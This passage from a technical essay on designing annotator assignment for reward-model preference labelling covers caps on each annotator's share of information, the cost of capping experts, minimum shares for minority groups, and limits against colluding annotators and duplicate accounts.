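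This cap limits access to a question, while τ limits the weight of the answers. If a reviewer gets the paper, their review still counts in full. An annotator who wants to influence one topic must first get questions on it, so a developer who lets people choose their tasks could use both caps.

### What it costs to cap an expert

Suppose ten annotators answer the same mix of questions, all near-ties. One is an expert with s = 2, and the others have s = 1. Information is proportional to s², so each of the expert's labels is as informative as four ordinary ones. If the expert answers all 100 questions, the total information is 400, counting an ordinary label as 1.

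Under a 50% cap, the expert can supply at most as much information as the others combined. If the expert gives x labels, the cap is reached when 4x = 100 − x, so x = 20 and the total is 80 + 80 = 160. The table repeats the calculation for other rules. Its last two columns show what happens if the expert always picks A while everyone else splits evenly, with β = 0.1.

| Rule | Expert's labels | Information | Labels needed, relative to the expert alone | Fitted lead of A | Factor by which the policy's odds for A rise |
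|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 400 | 1 | infinite | unlimited |
| 50% cap | 20 | 160 | 2.5 | 0.53 | about 200 |
| Equal assignment | 10 | 130 | 3.1 | 0.31 | 23 |
| 20% cap | 6 | 118 | 3.4 | 0.20 | 7.5 |
| 10% cap | 3 | 108 | 3.7 | 0.10 | 2.7 |

Introducing a cap adds more labels than tightening it does. A 50% cap multiplies the number of labels needed by 2.5. Tightening the cap from 50% to 10% adds only another 48%, and it cuts by four fifths the lead that a dishonest expert can create. A developer who has already accepted a 50% cap should therefore consider a much tighter one.

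In general, if an expert's label is worth R ordinary labels, a cap of τ multiplies the number of labels needed by

τ + (1 − τ) · R

as long as τ is at least 1/k and below 1. With R = 4 and τ = 20%, this is 0.2 + 3.2 = 3.4. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair that *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports, replacing 10,000 expert labels with 34,000 mixed ones would add between $2,400 and $16,800. That assumes everyone earns the same per label. If the expert charges four times as much as the others, the cap costs nothing, because a dollar buys the same information from anyone.

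The factor of 3.4 also applies only to near-ties. If the reward gap is 1, the expert's label is worth 2.1 ordinary ones and the factor for the same cap is 1.9. If the gap is 3, ordinary annotators are more informative than the expert, so the best design wouldn't use the expert and the cap has no effect.

When an annotator is an expert in only one field, the cap increases the number of labels needed only in that field. Suppose the design calls for 50 labels on religious consolation, where the expert has s = 2, and 50 on practical advice, where everyone has s = 1. Restoring full precision under a 20% cap takes 170 labels on religious consolation but still 50 on practical advice, so the total rises from 100 to 220.

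### When only specialists can judge

The most serious objection to a cap is that some questions have very few competent judges. Adding people who don't understand a question adds noise, and the penalty from the cap rises steeply as their consistency falls. If the other nine annotators have s = 0.5 instead of 1, the 20% cap carries a 13-fold penalty. If they can only guess, the capped problem has no usable solution, because only one person can supply any information about that direction, however many labels the others give.

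That result is useful in itself, because the developer learns before labelling that the plan has no way to detect a mistake by the specialist. One remedy is to hire more specialists. With two, the factor for a 20% cap falls from 3.4 to 2.8, and with five it falls to 1. The cap is expensive because expertise is scarce, so recruiting specialists may be a better use of the money than buying thousands of ordinary labels.

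Another remedy is to make the other annotators more consistent. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats consistency as a measure of an annotator's effort, which payment can change. Golden questions are ones whose answers the developer already knows. If better incentives raised the other nine annotators from s = 1 to s = 1.5, the cost of the 20% cap would fall to a factor of 1.6. But paying closer attention won't help annotators who lack the knowledge to judge a comparison.

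If neither remedy works, the developer can allow a higher share on that topic and record the exception. This is easier to defend for matters of fact, such as drug interactions, because the developer can check a pharmacist's answers against reference works. No comparable check exists for a chaplain's answers about how to comfort someone.

The developer also needs to be sure that the supposed expert really is more consistent. If consistency is estimated from agreement with other people, annotators who share the majority's views get higher scores. Showing annotators some comparisons twice, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, avoids this problem, because a dissenter who reliably prefers B would score as high as a reliable member of the majority. But annotators with strong preferences would also score high, so a high score wouldn't show that someone is an expert.

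### When a minority needs more weight

Crossed assignment, in which everyone answers the same mix of comparisons, gives a group influence in proportion to its size. Suppose that four of 100 annotators belong to a small religious community, and some comparisons concern its mourning customs. Those four would provide only 4% of the information about how the model should discuss these customs. They would also have little influence under the median rule, since four people out of 100 can rarely move a median.

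If only the four answer these comparisons, at least one of them has a share of 25% or more. A 10% cap rules this out, which looks like a conflict between protecting the group and limiting individuals. But the two aims need different constraints. For any group G and any direction v that matters to it, the developer can require that

sum over i in G of vᵀM_i v ≥ γ · vᵀM v

which gives the group at least a fraction γ of the information. This is linear in n_ic, so the problem stays convex. A group share of 60% with an individual cap of 10% needs at least six members. With only four available, the solver will report that the constraints conflict, and the developer has to recruit two more people or relax one of the limits.

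Conference organisers already use a softer version. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, add a reward to the objective when a paper has reviewers from different regions, fields or levels of seniority. Unlike a hard minimum, a reward lets the solver trade diversity against expertise.

The right size for γ depends on who ought to decide, so no optimality criterion can determine it. But the developer must state a value for γ to use the constraint.

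### Colluding annotators and duplicate accounts

A cap on each annotator's share doesn't prevent a coordinated group from having a large joint share. If F annotators coordinate, their joint share can reach F · τ, so with a 2% cap, 25 accounts can provide half of the information about a topic. The joint effect of malicious voters also grows with their number under the rule of Allouah and colleagues.

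When the developer knows which annotators are connected, it can cap their combined share by limiting the sum of M_i over the group to τ_G · M. This constraint is another linear matrix inequality. The groups might be people who share an employer, a labelling vendor, a payment account or a device.

Results from peer review suggest that such limits can have little effect on match quality. Jecmen and colleagues divided reviewers at random into groups of 15 and allowed no two members of a group on the same paper. The best match was as good as with the 50% cap alone. Even with three groups of 811 reviewers each, it was 99.1% as good. They also prove that enforcing separate limits for arbitrary pairs of reviewers on the same paper is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Cui and colleagues use penalties instead of strict limits to discourage assigning past co-authors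 to the same paper, and their method handles more than 20,000 papers and 20,000 reviewers in under 20 minutes.

Often the developer doesn't know which annotators are connected. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes reviewers who find partners among strangers on public social platforms, so no record of shared papers or employers links them. A tighter individual cap limits such groups even when the developer can't identify them. If each annotator's share is capped at 2%, no ten annotators can exceed 20% together, but this requires at least 50 annotators who can judge every topic.

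Random assignment also protects against collusion. Suppose ten of 100 annotators collude. If they can pick their tasks, they can supply every label on one rare topic. Under crossed assignment, they hold 10% of the information in each direction. If the developer draws three annotators at random for each comparison, the colluders form a majority on 2.6% of comparisons.

Random assignment also makes it harder for colluders to trust each other. Xing and Brian argue that colluding reviewers need to know whether their partners kept the agreement. When assignments are random, reviewers can't tell a partner who never bid for the agreed paper from one who bid and didn't get it. Annotators who agree to influence a topic would face similar uncertainty if they couldn't see who received which questions.

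Duplicate accounts are harder to deal with, because one person can create them without trusting anyone else. With 20 of 120 accounts, that person has a 17% share under crossed assignment, while the records list 20 people with less than 1% each. A strict limit per account may encourage duplicates, since opening another account is the only way to answer more questions. A developer therefore has to verify that each account belongs to a different person before any of these limits can work as intended.
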